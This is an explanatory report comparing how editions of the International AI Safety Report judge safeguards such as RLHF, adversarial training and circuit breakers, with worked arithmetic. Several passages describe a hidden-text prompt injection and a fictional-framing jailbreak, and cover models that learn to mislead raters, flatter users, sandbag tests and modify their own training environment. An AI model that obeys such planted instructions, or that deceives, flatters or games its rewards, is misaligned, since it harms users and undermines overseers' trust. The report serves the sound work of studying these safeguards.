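# What the International AI Safety Report has concluded about technical safeguards, 2024 to 2026

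## The five documents and how to compare their verdicts

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI. This term covers AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including chatbots, image generators and coding agents. The governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 agreed to support the report, and the UK Government commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a state research body, and provides operational support, according to the report's Office of the Chair.

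Governments choose some of the advisers, but the writers keep full discretion over the content. For the interim report of May 2024, 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel. In that report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel for shaping the scope and commenting on the full draft. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, had joined by January 2025. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the panel in 2024 and 2025 but is not among the 29 countries that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list.

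The writers also recommend no specific policies. Bengio (2025) stated this rule in the opening pages of the first full report, *International AI Safety Report*, and the 2026 writers repeated it. They describe what a safeguard achieves and where it fails, and leave policymakers to weigh the two. From here on, "verdict" means a judgment of this kind, usually a claim about a safeguard's benefits paired with one about its limits.

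### The editions

The interim report came out in time for the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the first full report came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Because significant changes in AI can happen within months or even weeks, shorter reports now cover the most important ones between full editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the First Key Update). The Second Key Update covers risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The web pages on which Australia's government republished the two updates date them 15 October (Australian Department of Industry, *First key update*, 2025) and 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025). The second full report appeared in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India.

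| Edition | Date | Stated purpose | Contributors | Where the writers judge safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | A step towards a shared international understanding of AI risks and ways to mitigate them | 75 experts | Chapter 5, mainly 5.2 and 5.3 |
| 2025 report | January 2025 | Scientific information to support informed policymaking | 96 experts | Section 3.4 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Major changes since January 2025 in capabilities, and what they imply for risks | 18 named writers, no total | No section; scattered remarks |
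| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Overview of developments in risk management and technical mitigation since January 2025 | 13 named writers, no total | Section 2 |
| 2026 report | February 2026 | An up-to-date, internationally shared assessment, to help policymakers act while evidence is incomplete | Over 100 experts | Section 3.3 and its summary table (Table 3.6) |

The contributor counts are not directly comparable. The totals for the three longer editions include the panel and the senior advisers, while the Key Updates list their writers but give no total. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) mentions more than 100 experts, but that figure is for the Report as a whole.

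Web and news searches found no edition later than February 2026. The Australian pages, last revised on 1 June 2026, still list two Key Updates, though their count starts in January 2025 and would be weak evidence on its own. On 1 July 2026 the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That report could be mistaken for a sixth edition because Bengio co-chairs the panel too, but the panel is a separate body, with 40 members on three-year terms and a fuller report due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

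The First Key Update contains little about technical safeguards. It covers reasoning models, agents and coding, and their consequences for biological risk, cyber attack and defence, AI companions, jobs and the monitoring of AI systems. It mainly reports what developers have done about safeguards. Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind added mitigations to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after finding what it considered an early warning sign. Bengio and colleagues present these measures as precautions and do not assess how well they work. They note, in the passage on biology, that users can get round many current safeguards, for instance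 by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. They also leave open whether reading a model's written reasoning for warning signs will prove reliable.

That leaves four editions with verdicts to compare. The 2025 report came eight months after the interim report, the Second Key Update ten months after that, and the 2026 report only about ten weeks later. The Second Key Update's thirteen writers all appear in the 2026 contributor list, eleven as writers and two as advisers to the chair, so where the update and the 2026 report differ, the cause is more likely space or phrasing than a change of mind. Authorship changed more earlier in 2025, when Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over from Daniel Privitera as lead writers, though Stephen Casper, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was in the writing group for all four editions.

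### How developers make a model, and where the safeguards go

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, mathematical structures of connected nodes loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection has a weight, a number that expresses its strength. The weights largely determine the model's output for a given input, and training consists of adjusting them.

Pre-training begins once developers have collected and cleaned the data. The model produces random outputs at first. Developers feed it vast amounts of text, code and images, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each mistake so that it does a little better. After millions or billions of examples, the model has learned facts and patterns across a wide range of subjects. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio put the computation in early 2025 at roughly 10 billion times what state-of-the-art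 training used in 2010. The resulting base model has general knowledge, some of which could help a criminal, and developers have not yet trained it to refuse requests.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of material. In a typical round, researchers give the base model tasks, mark good responses as positive examples and mistakes as negative ones, and update the weights to make responses like the good ones more likely. Then they test the model and repeat the process. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour, often feedback from thousands of contract workers, though developers increasingly use other AI models to provide some of that feedback.

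Developers combine a finished model with an interface, tools and often filters to build a system, which is what most people use. GPT-4o, for example, was a model, and ChatGPT was a system built around it. The difference matters for safety because a developer can put a safeguard in the model's weights or in the system around them. It matters even more for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify the weights without the filters on the developer's servers.

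In the Second Key Update Bengio and colleagues sort safeguards by the moment at which they apply:

- Training safeguards change the model itself. Developers can remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, reward the model for responses that people prefer, or attack it with hostile inputs and train it to resist them.
- Deployment safeguards surround a model once it is part of a product. A filter may block a harmful question before the model sees it, or block the answer before the user does, and a monitor may flag suspicious behaviour for a person to look at.
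- Post-deployment safeguards help people trace what AI systems have produced once it is out in the world. A watermark, for instance, enters the content at the moment of generation, but its use comes later, when someone wants to know where an image came from.

Defence-in-depth means stacking safeguards from different stages so that one may catch what another misses. The 2026 report uses nearly the same three groups. The interim report divided safeguards more coarsely, with one part on training more trustworthy models and another on monitoring and intervention, and it put detection of AI-generated content under monitoring. So a safeguard can move to a different heading between editions without anyone changing their opinion of it.

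### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of the evidence on safeguards comes from people trying to break them, and two kinds of attack are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose input gets the model to break the developer's rules and do something it was trained to refuse. For example, someone who is refused instructions for making a poison might ask instead for a thriller scene in which a chemist explains the recipe to an apprentice.

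A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in material that an AI system processes, meant to make the system act against its user or developer. Suppose an assistant reads a person's email and can send replies. A stranger emails that person and hides an instruction in white text on a white background for any AI that reads it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The stranger never talks to the assistant, and the user has done nothing wrong and may never notice.

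The two need different defences. Teaching a model to recognise harmful requests helps with the poison recipe but much less with the invoices, since forwarding an invoice is an ordinary request and the only problem is who is asking. To catch that, the model would have to keep track of where each instruction came from.

The editions do not keep to this distinction. The Second Key Update describes prompt injection as giving a model specific inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, which covers most jailbreaks. A few months later, Bengio and colleagues use "jailbreaks" for adversarial prompting in general. A success rate for prompt injection in the November update may therefore include attacks that a security engineer would call jailbreaks, so comparing it with a jailbreak figure requires checking what the testers did.

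### Comparing two verdicts

No edition scores safeguards on a scale. The verdicts are prose written by many people, so comparing them consistently requires a rule. Their regular structure makes this easier. Each of the 17 entries in the 2026 report's summary table pairs what the technique does well with a qualification introduced by "however" or "but".

Each verdict can be separated into a claim about the safeguard's benefits, a claim about its limits, the effort an attacker needs (skill, time, money, number of tries and access to the weights), and the words used for frequency and degree, such as "can", "sometimes", "routinely" or "relatively high". Readers tend to skim these words, but they often account for most of the change between editions.

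Attacker effort deserves its own line because figures mean little without it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attempts within a fixed budget, that achieve their aim. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% per try, ten tries give about 40% and a hundred give over 99%, so 5% and 40% could both be accurate figures for the same safeguard. Real tries are not independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal and some requests may never succeed however often they are repeated, so the formula is only a guide to how much the number of attempts can change the result.

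Once the parts are separated, each gets one of three labels. A part hardened if the later edition states it with fewer qualifiers or supports it with a measurement. It softened if the later edition uses more qualifiers or a weaker word. It stayed hedged if both editions give some version of "useful but imperfect" without measuring how useful or how imperfect.

For example, suppose a committee reviews door locks every year. In an earlier review it writes, "Keypad locks can help to keep intruders out, but a determined intruder may sometimes get past them." In a later one it writes, "Keypad locks keep out most casual intruders, but a trained intruder opens one in three of them within five minutes."

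| Part | Earlier wording | Later wording | Change | For or against the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | can help to keep intruders out | keep out most casual intruders | Hardened | For |
| Limit | may get past them | opens them | Hardened | Against |
| Effort | determination | training and five minutes | Hardened | Cannot tell |
| Frequency | sometimes | one in three | Hardened | Cannot tell |

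Every part of the verdict hardened, yet the committee has not turned against keypad locks. The last column therefore has to be separate from the one before it. "Hardened" describes how firmly the writers state a claim, and a firmer claim can count for or against a safeguard. The same is true of a softened claim. If the committee had written that a trained intruder "might occasionally" open a lock, the claim about the lock's limits would have softened, which would favour the lock.

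Two entries are marked "cannot tell" because the earlier review gave no figure to compare with "one in three". It said only "sometimes", which a reader could take to mean one in ten or half, so the later figure could seem alarming or reassuring. The benefit claim has also narrowed, from intruders to casual intruders. A careful comparison would record that next to the label, because a claim can become firmer by covering less.

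Wording can change between documents even when the evidence has not. The writers may change, as they did in 2025, and a Key Update has less room for qualifications than a full report. The scope can change too. The 2026 report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel, and drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 report had covered. The 2025 section on safeguards included a subsection on technical methods for privacy, and if the 2026 report does not mention one of those methods, that is not a judgment on it. Readers can check whether the later sentence relies on a source that the earlier one lacked. If it does, the new wording probably reflects newer findings. If not, it is safest to record only a change of phrasing.

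## Preference-based fine-tuning

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers train a base model on judgments of which of its outputs are better, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). All four editions that assess safeguards assess RLHF, and they repeatedly raise the problem that it rewards answers people approve of, while people sometimes approve of wrong answers. How much this matters depends on arithmetic that none of the editions includes.

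### From comparisons to a trained model

A developer gives the model a prompt, collects two responses and asks a person, the rater, which one is better. The rater does not need to score either response. The developer repeats this with many prompts and raters.

The developer then trains a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward *r*. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

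P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A gap of 0 means the rater is as likely to choose one as the other, and a gap of 2 means A wins 88% of the time. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises a loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

If the reward model already scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, the loss is only 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the gap.

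Raters often disagree about the same pair. If a share *q* of them choose A, the slope of the average loss is σ(gap) − *q*, so the loss is smallest where σ(gap) equals *q*. The gap is then ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)), the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A. The reward model therefore learns how the raters voted, and the loss doesn't measure whether they were right.

In the last step the developer trains the original model to produce responses with high rewards, while charging it for moving away from where it started:

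maximise: average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Developers need such a penalty because the reward model is a good guide only to text like the text that raters saw. Without the penalty, the model would eventually produce strange responses that score well but that no rater would have liked.

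In the exact solution to this optimisation, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β). The odds between any two responses are therefore multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their values of *r*.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model without a separate reward model. They rearrange the last formula to express the reward gap between two responses in terms of the model's own probabilities, then apply the same pairwise loss. The method still learns from the raters' votes, so their mistakes still affect the model.

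### What happens when raters prefer the wrong answer

Suppose a user says that antibiotics should clear up her cold and asks whether she is right. The model could warmly agree, which would be wrong, or correct her. Raters who are unsure of the medical facts choose the flattering answer 60% of the time.

The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in favour of the wrong, flattering answer. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(4.05), which is about 58. If the starting model gave it 20% of the time, training raises its odds from 1 to 4 to about 14 to 1. The model then gives that answer 93.5% of the time, although the raters favoured it only 60 to 40.

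The divergence penalty does not prevent this because the move pays for itself. Going from 20% to 93.5% raises the average reward by 0.30 and costs 0.13 in penalty. A higher β makes the same move more expensive:

| β | Odds of the flattering answer multiply by | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 93.5% |
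| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.9% |

Training pushes a model toward 93.5%, but in practice the model may not get there. It can word its answer in countless ways, the reward model's scores are only estimates for prompts that no rater saw, and developers usually stop training before reaching the optimum.

The same arithmetic also supports using the method. If 60% of raters prefer the correct answer instead, training with β = 0.1 cuts the probability of the flattering answer from 20% to 0.4%. A slim majority of raters is enough to produce a reliable behavior, and whether that behavior is good depends on which answer the majority prefers.

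Random rater error does less damage than a shared bias towards flattery, which can reverse the direction of the reward gap. Suppose careful raters would choose the correct answer 90% of the time, but on 30% of comparisons the rater is tired and chooses at random. The correct answer still wins 78% of the votes, so the reward gap shrinks but keeps its direction. Collecting more votes reduces the noise from tired raters but doesn't correct a shared bias. If 60% of raters' votes favour the wrong answer, a developer can estimate that share to within about five points either way with 100 votes and about half a point with 10,000, but the extra votes only make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference.

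### The four verdicts

| Edition | Benefit | Limit | Help for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Developers' strategies exist, but are of limited viability and reliability | Human error and bias; approval is an imperfect stand-in for benefit | Highly preliminary |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | Progress, though "fundamentally limited" | Can lead models to mislead people on hard questions | Modest progress, not used to train general-purpose AI |
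| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Well established | Feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete | New tools, with varying effectiveness |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | Effective | Over-optimising for approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic | Limited reliability; use in leading models not publicly known |

The interim and 2025 editions assess the benefit of safety training in general. Only the last two editions assess the benefit of RLHF separately.

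The First Key Update has no entry on preference-based fine-tuning, but it records a change in what developers reward. Bengio and colleagues explain that earlier reinforcement learning trained models to follow instructions and hold natural conversations, whereas newer methods reward them for solving problems correctly. In the example above, a checker that scored the correct answer 1 and the wrong one 0 would almost eliminate the wrong answer, whatever the raters thought. Such checkers work for arithmetic or for programs that must pass tests, but they are of little use for advice, tact or judgments about risk, where someone still has to say which answer is better. The later conclusions about human feedback mostly concern cases like these.

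### Rater error and sycophancy

The May 2024 report attributes the weakness mainly to human raters, whose attention, comprehension and trustworthiness are imperfect. It adds that training highly capable systems can amplify slight imperfections in their feedback. The jump from 60% to 93.5% is an example.

The interim report also identified a problem that better raters would not remove. Developers train chatbots to produce text that people rate highly, but what users approve of does not always benefit them. The report cited research in which several widely used chatbots sometimes matched their stated views to the user's regardless of the truth. This is sycophancy, which the 2026 glossary defines as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means giving them inaccurate or harmful information. The concern dates from the first edition, although the interim passage does not use the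 word.

The studies that the later editions cite make the 60% in the example look reasonable. *Style Over Substance*, a 2023 paper by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji, found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found that all five were consistently sycophantic. They also examined existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and reward models both sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, so people's votes are at least part of the cause of sycophancy.

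Raters may also pick up errors from the AI systems they work with. In 2025, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported experiments with 1,401 participants in which people who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves. Both the Second Key Update and the 2026 report cite this work. The experiments did not involve paid raters scoring chatbot answers, so they show a risk to the quality of feedback but not how much it affects RLHF.

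The editions suggest collecting more feedback and making it more detailed. Detailed comments carry more information than a bare choice but take longer to collect, while feedback from AI models increases the volume. By the arithmetic above, more feedback reduces the error from inconsistent raters but not from a bias they share, and an AI rater trained on human votes may well inherit that bias. The interim report also notes that fine-tuning involves little human oversight compared with the trillions of data points used in pre-training. Feedback may therefore fail to remove harmful knowledge the model already has.

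The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, concluded that better feedback data was "unlikely to be a solution on its own" unless developers rethought how they train these systems. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 kept most of that passage, but it dropped the clause about rethinking training and described better data as "likely to form only a part of the solution". The later wording is slightly more favorable, but neither sentence specifies how much better data would help.

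### Models that learn to mislead raters

The larger change in the 2025 report concerned what models learn from this training. The May 2024 report had described raters who make mistakes. The January 2025 report cited growing evidence that training which relies heavily on imperfect human feedback leads models to mislead people on difficult questions by making errors harder to spot. It defined misleading outputs as false but convincing ones, so the claim does not require that the model intends to mislead.

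The main evidence came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues. They used RLHF to train models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong outputs as correct rose by 24% for the questions and 18% for the programs.

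This can happen without anyone rewarding dishonesty on purpose. When a question is easy, raters can see which answer is right, so that answer gets a higher reward. When they can't tell, correctness adds almost nothing to the reward, but raters still favour answers that are confident, fluent and plausibly argued, and training reinforces those traits. Giving raters more time or better tools would probably have reduced the effect, so the experiment is strongest as evidence about questions that raters find hard. Bengio kept that restriction in his wording.

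Two other studies in the 2025 report used simulated environments. In one, an AI learned to hide information or exploit its supervisor's biases to get positive feedback. In the other, an AI learned to modify its own training environment to increase its reward. Both results depended on the AI having enough information about how to do this. They make the mechanism more credible, but simulations built to allow cheating are weak evidence of how often commercial models cheat.

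The First Key Update describes a small number of demonstrations in which models gave outputs that could mislead evaluators, for instance by underperforming on a test, but it does not trace that behaviour to approval training. Performing badly on a test of dangerous abilities is quite different from giving a wrong answer that a rater will like, and counting both as "deception" would overstate the case against RLHF.

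### Helping raters to judge better

When raters cannot recognise a good answer, one remedy is to help them judge. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and they test whether it lets a person steer an AI system to correctly do a task that the person could not do or check alone.

The best-known method is debate. The AI system argues with itself over the correct answer, and a human evaluator reads the exchange and decides which side to believe. The developer then trains the model on the evaluator's decisions. Developers hope that evaluators can spot a false claim more easily when the other side has an incentive to attack it.

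In the antibiotics example, a debate makes the flattering answer less likely after training only if it gets most raters to prefer the other answer. If the debate cuts their preference for the flattering answer from 60% to 52%, training with β = 0.1 still raises that answer's probability from 20% to 36%. If it cuts their preference to 45%, the probability falls to about 3%. An experiment that reports only the average improvement in judges' accuracy therefore omits the most useful result, the number of questions on which the majority changed sides.

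The May 2024 interim report called published research on scalable oversight highly preliminary. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report said that debate could help human evaluators find the right answers to hard questions, and that preliminary work suggested it could also provide a better training incentive. The positive training result came from a simple reading comprehension task, and results on other tasks, such as mathematics problems, were mixed. The report listed as an evidence gap whether scalable oversight could do much to make models trustworthy on hard problems.

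An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report stated that developers had not used these methods for helping raters to train general-purpose AI systems. The February 2026 edition states instead that the extent of their use in the most advanced models is not publicly known, and that they have limited reliability. The change in the statement about use could reflect new practice inside companies or only greater caution about what outsiders can know. Neither edition gives a figure for how much these methods help raters.

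### Refinements and a public failure in 2025

By November 2025, Bengio had called RLHF "well-established" and said its weakness was that the feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Inconsistent feedback shrinks the gap between the rewards for better and worse responses, and systematic flaws can reverse it. Where feedback is incomplete, the reward model has no human preferences to learn from and must extrapolate.

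The Second Key Update lists several refinements, including methods that find and correct misleading patterns in human feedback. It cites a 2025 conference paper by Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar, who treat preference learning as a problem of cause and effect. The aim is to tell whether raters chose a response for the quality the developer cares about or for something that happened to come with it. For instance, if raters favour long answers and correct answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length.

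Other work gives raters, or AI models acting as raters, tools for finding errors in a response. Bengio cites a method in which AI systems criticise their own criticisms and a benchmark of how well models repair code after feedback. Open-source projects, including HelpSteer3-Preference and Tulu 3, have also published preference datasets, code and training recipes so that researchers outside the large companies can reproduce and test the methods. Bengio describes all of this work without giving effect sizes. According to the update's summary of training methods, their effectiveness varies across settings and uses.

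In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and restored an earlier version. The company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and the update's other changes had together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the checks used to decide on the release tested specifically for sycophancy.

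Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of the new signal from the other changes in that update, so this case is weaker evidence about the mechanism than a controlled experiment, but stronger evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The usual check of whether people liked the new model could not have caught the fault, because the fault was that people liked it. OpenAI corrected the problem by going back to the earlier model, which only a developer that controls the servers can do.

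The Second Key Update, published seven months later, covers RLHF in a single paragraph that does not mention the episode or use the word "sycophancy".

### How far the verdict hardened

The one entry for RLHF in the 2026 summary table is the firmest statement on the method in any edition. It calls RLHF "an effective way to have models learn beneficial behaviours" and warns that over-optimising for human approval can make models behave deceptively or sycophantically.

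The claim about the limits of preference-based fine-tuning has become stronger since the interim report. In 2024 the faults were human error, human bias and chatbots that agree with their users, while the 2026 report says that the training itself can produce deceptive behaviour. Most of this change had happened by January 2025, when Bengio could cite an experiment with human judges. Since then the wording has become stronger in one way and weaker in another. The 2026 table uses "deceptively", which it does not define but which is a stronger word than "misleading". However, the 2025 report attributed the fault to existing training methods as developers used them, while the 2026 table attributes it to "over-optimisation", which could suggest that a moderate amount of training is safe. The table of β values partly supports that reading, since the flattering answer becomes the most likely one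 only when the penalty is low. But that answer still becomes more likely at every value of β, because the raters prefer it.

The 2026 claim about deception and sycophancy also has an older source than its wording suggests. The table cites a 2023 survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whose first author, Stephen Casper, is also one of the report's writers. The survey predates the interim report, so the stronger sentence in 2026 is not by itself evidence of a new finding. The 2026 section on safeguards does not describe the experiment with time-limited judges either. The 2026 writers mainly add examples. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, and the model calls it lovely without pointing out that its last line has six syllables instead of five. In another, the question is whether a 75-year-old with atrial fibrillation, kidney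 disease and a history of falls should take the blood thinner warfarin. Even an experienced doctor would need time to assess the model's reply, and in such situations convincing answers can beat correct ones.

More careful raters would not settle another of the examples, in which a family disagrees about euthanasia for a comatose uncle and a relative asks the model how to weigh in. The pairwise loss treats a 60–40 split over euthanasia, which is a real disagreement, the same way as a 60–40 split over a medical fact, which is an error to correct. Left alone, the training would turn the majority's view into the model's near-certain answer. The 2026 report therefore discusses pluralistic alignment, a family of techniques for balancing competing preferences, for example by declining to answer some controversial questions or by adapting to each user. Adapting to each user deliberately reintroduces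 sycophancy, at least on matters of opinion.

Across editions, the report's claims about the benefits of RLHF have strengthened more than its claims about the limits, and on less evidence. The interim report described developers' strategies as having limited reliability, the November update called RLHF well established, and the 2026 table calls it effective. "Well established" describes how widely developers use a method, not how well it works. For "effective", the table cites one source, marked with an asterisk to show that it comes from an AI company or from authors mostly affiliated with AI companies. No edition reports how much more often a model behaves well after RLHF than before it.

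Such a measurement would test the same model before and after training, using a criterion that does not depend on the raters' approval, such as whether the answers are true. The 2024 experiment on misleading answers did this for two hard tasks and found no gain in accuracy. RLHF may still be effective elsewhere, because much of what developers want from it is easy for a rater to see, such as following an instruction, keeping a civil tone or refusing an obviously criminal request. The example with raters who are right 60% of the time shows how powerful the training could be in those cases. But the editions support this benefit only with the method's wide use and a company-affiliated citation, while their evidence for its limit includes controlled experiments.

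## Adversarial training

Preference-based fine-tuning prepares a model for the kinds of prompt that raters see, but someone seeking harmful help will send other kinds. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model, collect the inputs that make it misbehave, and train it to handle them properly. All four editions that judge safeguards conclude that this helps but isn't enough, though they differ on why. The interim report of May 2024 gave three specific reasons, and the 2026 report keeps only one of them as a limit of this method.

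### The training loop and the search inside it

Developers begin with a list of things the model should refuse to do, such as writing malware. People or programs then look for inputs that get the model to do them anyway (red-teaming). Developers pair each successful input with the response they wanted, usually a refusal, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. They mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that trains on refusals alone will start refusing everything. Then they repeat the process on the updated model.

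Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote this loop as a single optimisation problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

minimise over θ: average over x of [ maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a training example, S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker may use, and the loss L is a number that grows as the model's response gets worse. The attacker looks for the altered input with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the developer adjusts the weights to make that loss as low as possible (the outer minimum).

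The result is only as good as the inner search. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model, and three attacks on them exist:

| | Loss under attack 1 | Loss under attack 2 | Loss under attack 3 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Version B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A developer who knows all three attacks picks version B. A developer who has found only attacks 1 and 2 sees worst losses of 0.3 for version A and 0.9 for version B, and picks A, which does four times worse against attack 3. So an incomplete search can steer training towards the weaker model.

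With images, the search is manageable. The usual rule lets an attacker change every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Because pixel values can change in tiny steps, the attacker can use calculus to find which way to adjust each one to raise the loss, and a few rounds of adjustment come close to the worst permitted image. Madry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network correctly classified 95.2% of untouched photographs but only 3.5% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, it was 87.3% of untouched photographs and 45.8% of attacked ones.

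Text is much harder to search. There are no intermediate steps between one word and another, so the calculus gives only a rough hint about which change to try. A model that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 also has 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of twenty pieces. A computer trying a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. S(x) has no natural boundary either, since a user can send a long conversation, a document or a picture. The interim report and the 2025 report both call a thorough search intractable for this reason, so developers train against whatever sample of attacks they can find.

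### Training on internal states instead of words

A model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are its internal states, and they can move in tiny steps even though words cannot. Latent adversarial training moves the attacker's search there:

minimise over θ: average over x of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ)) ]

The early layers h turn the input into an internal state, the later layers g turn that state into a response, and δ is a change of size at most ε that the developer adds to the state. A model that behaves well under every such change should also behave well on any wording that changes the state by at most ε, including wordings nobody has thought of.

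This reasoning has two gaps. A real attack may push the state further than ε. Some pushes within ε may also correspond to no possible text, so training against them would waste effort and perhaps make the model less useful. Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues tested a closely related method in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). They trained small models from five families against changes to the numbers that represent the input words, and found that the resistance carried over to attacks made of real text.

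Circuit breakers go further and skip the search for attacks. Andy Zou, Long Phan and colleagues introduced them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their method needs a set of harmful responses, a set of ordinary conversations and a frozen copy of the original model. It combines two penalties:

on harmful text: max(0, cos(old state, new state))
on ordinary text: distance(old state, new state)

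The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The harmful-text penalty therefore pushes the model's states away from those it previously had while producing harmful answers, while the ordinary-text penalty keeps its other states from changing. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its output breaks off or turns into nonsense. In principle, the method of attack matters little, so the developer needs examples of harmful output but not of attacks.

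### Attacks that the developers did not train on

Methods like these respond to the first limit in the interim report, that adversarial training generally needs an example of a failure before it can fix it. The report called the result a game of "cat and mouse", in which developers patch each weakness after someone finds it. It mentioned training on internal states as a proposal and described the research as still preliminary.

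Zou and colleagues compared three small models, all derived from Mistral 7B. The first had only ordinary refusal training. The second, R2D2, came from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, and was adversarially trained against an automated search that assembles strings of characters. The third had circuit breakers, and its training included none of the tested attacks. Usefulness is the score on MT-Bench, which grades chat answers out of 10.

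| | Refusal training | Adversarial training (R2D2) | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, average over ten test settings | 77% | 32% | 10% |
| Under the automated string search | 89% | 8% | 11% |
| Under requests that another AI model rewrites | 70% | 60% | 23% |
| Usefulness | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

Adversarial training nearly stopped the attack used in training but did little against a different one. Circuit breakers were a few points worse than adversarial training against the first attack but far better against others. On a newer model, Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut harmful answers by about 90%.

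The averages understate the risk in every column, though. An attacker can try several methods, so the chance that at least one works is no lower than the figure for the most successful one, which is at least 23% for circuit breakers. *MixAT* (2025), by Csaba Dékány and colleagues, measures this by counting a request as a failure if any attack in a set gets through. By that measure, earlier defences failed on more than half of requests, while the paper's own method, which trains on real text and numerical pushes together, failed on fewer than a fifth. That is a clear gain, but the set contained only attacks that existed when the researchers trained the model.

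Attackers who adapt to a defence have undone most of these results:

- Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) broke R2D2 on every one of their test requests with a simple attack that they had tailored to it, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*.
- Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler (2024) reached 100% against circuit breakers by improving an attack that the original authors had already tried. It requires the model's weights, so it matters for open-weight models and not for a model on a company's server.
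- Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024) paid people to talk models round over several turns of conversation. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit rates, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. This needs no access to the weights.
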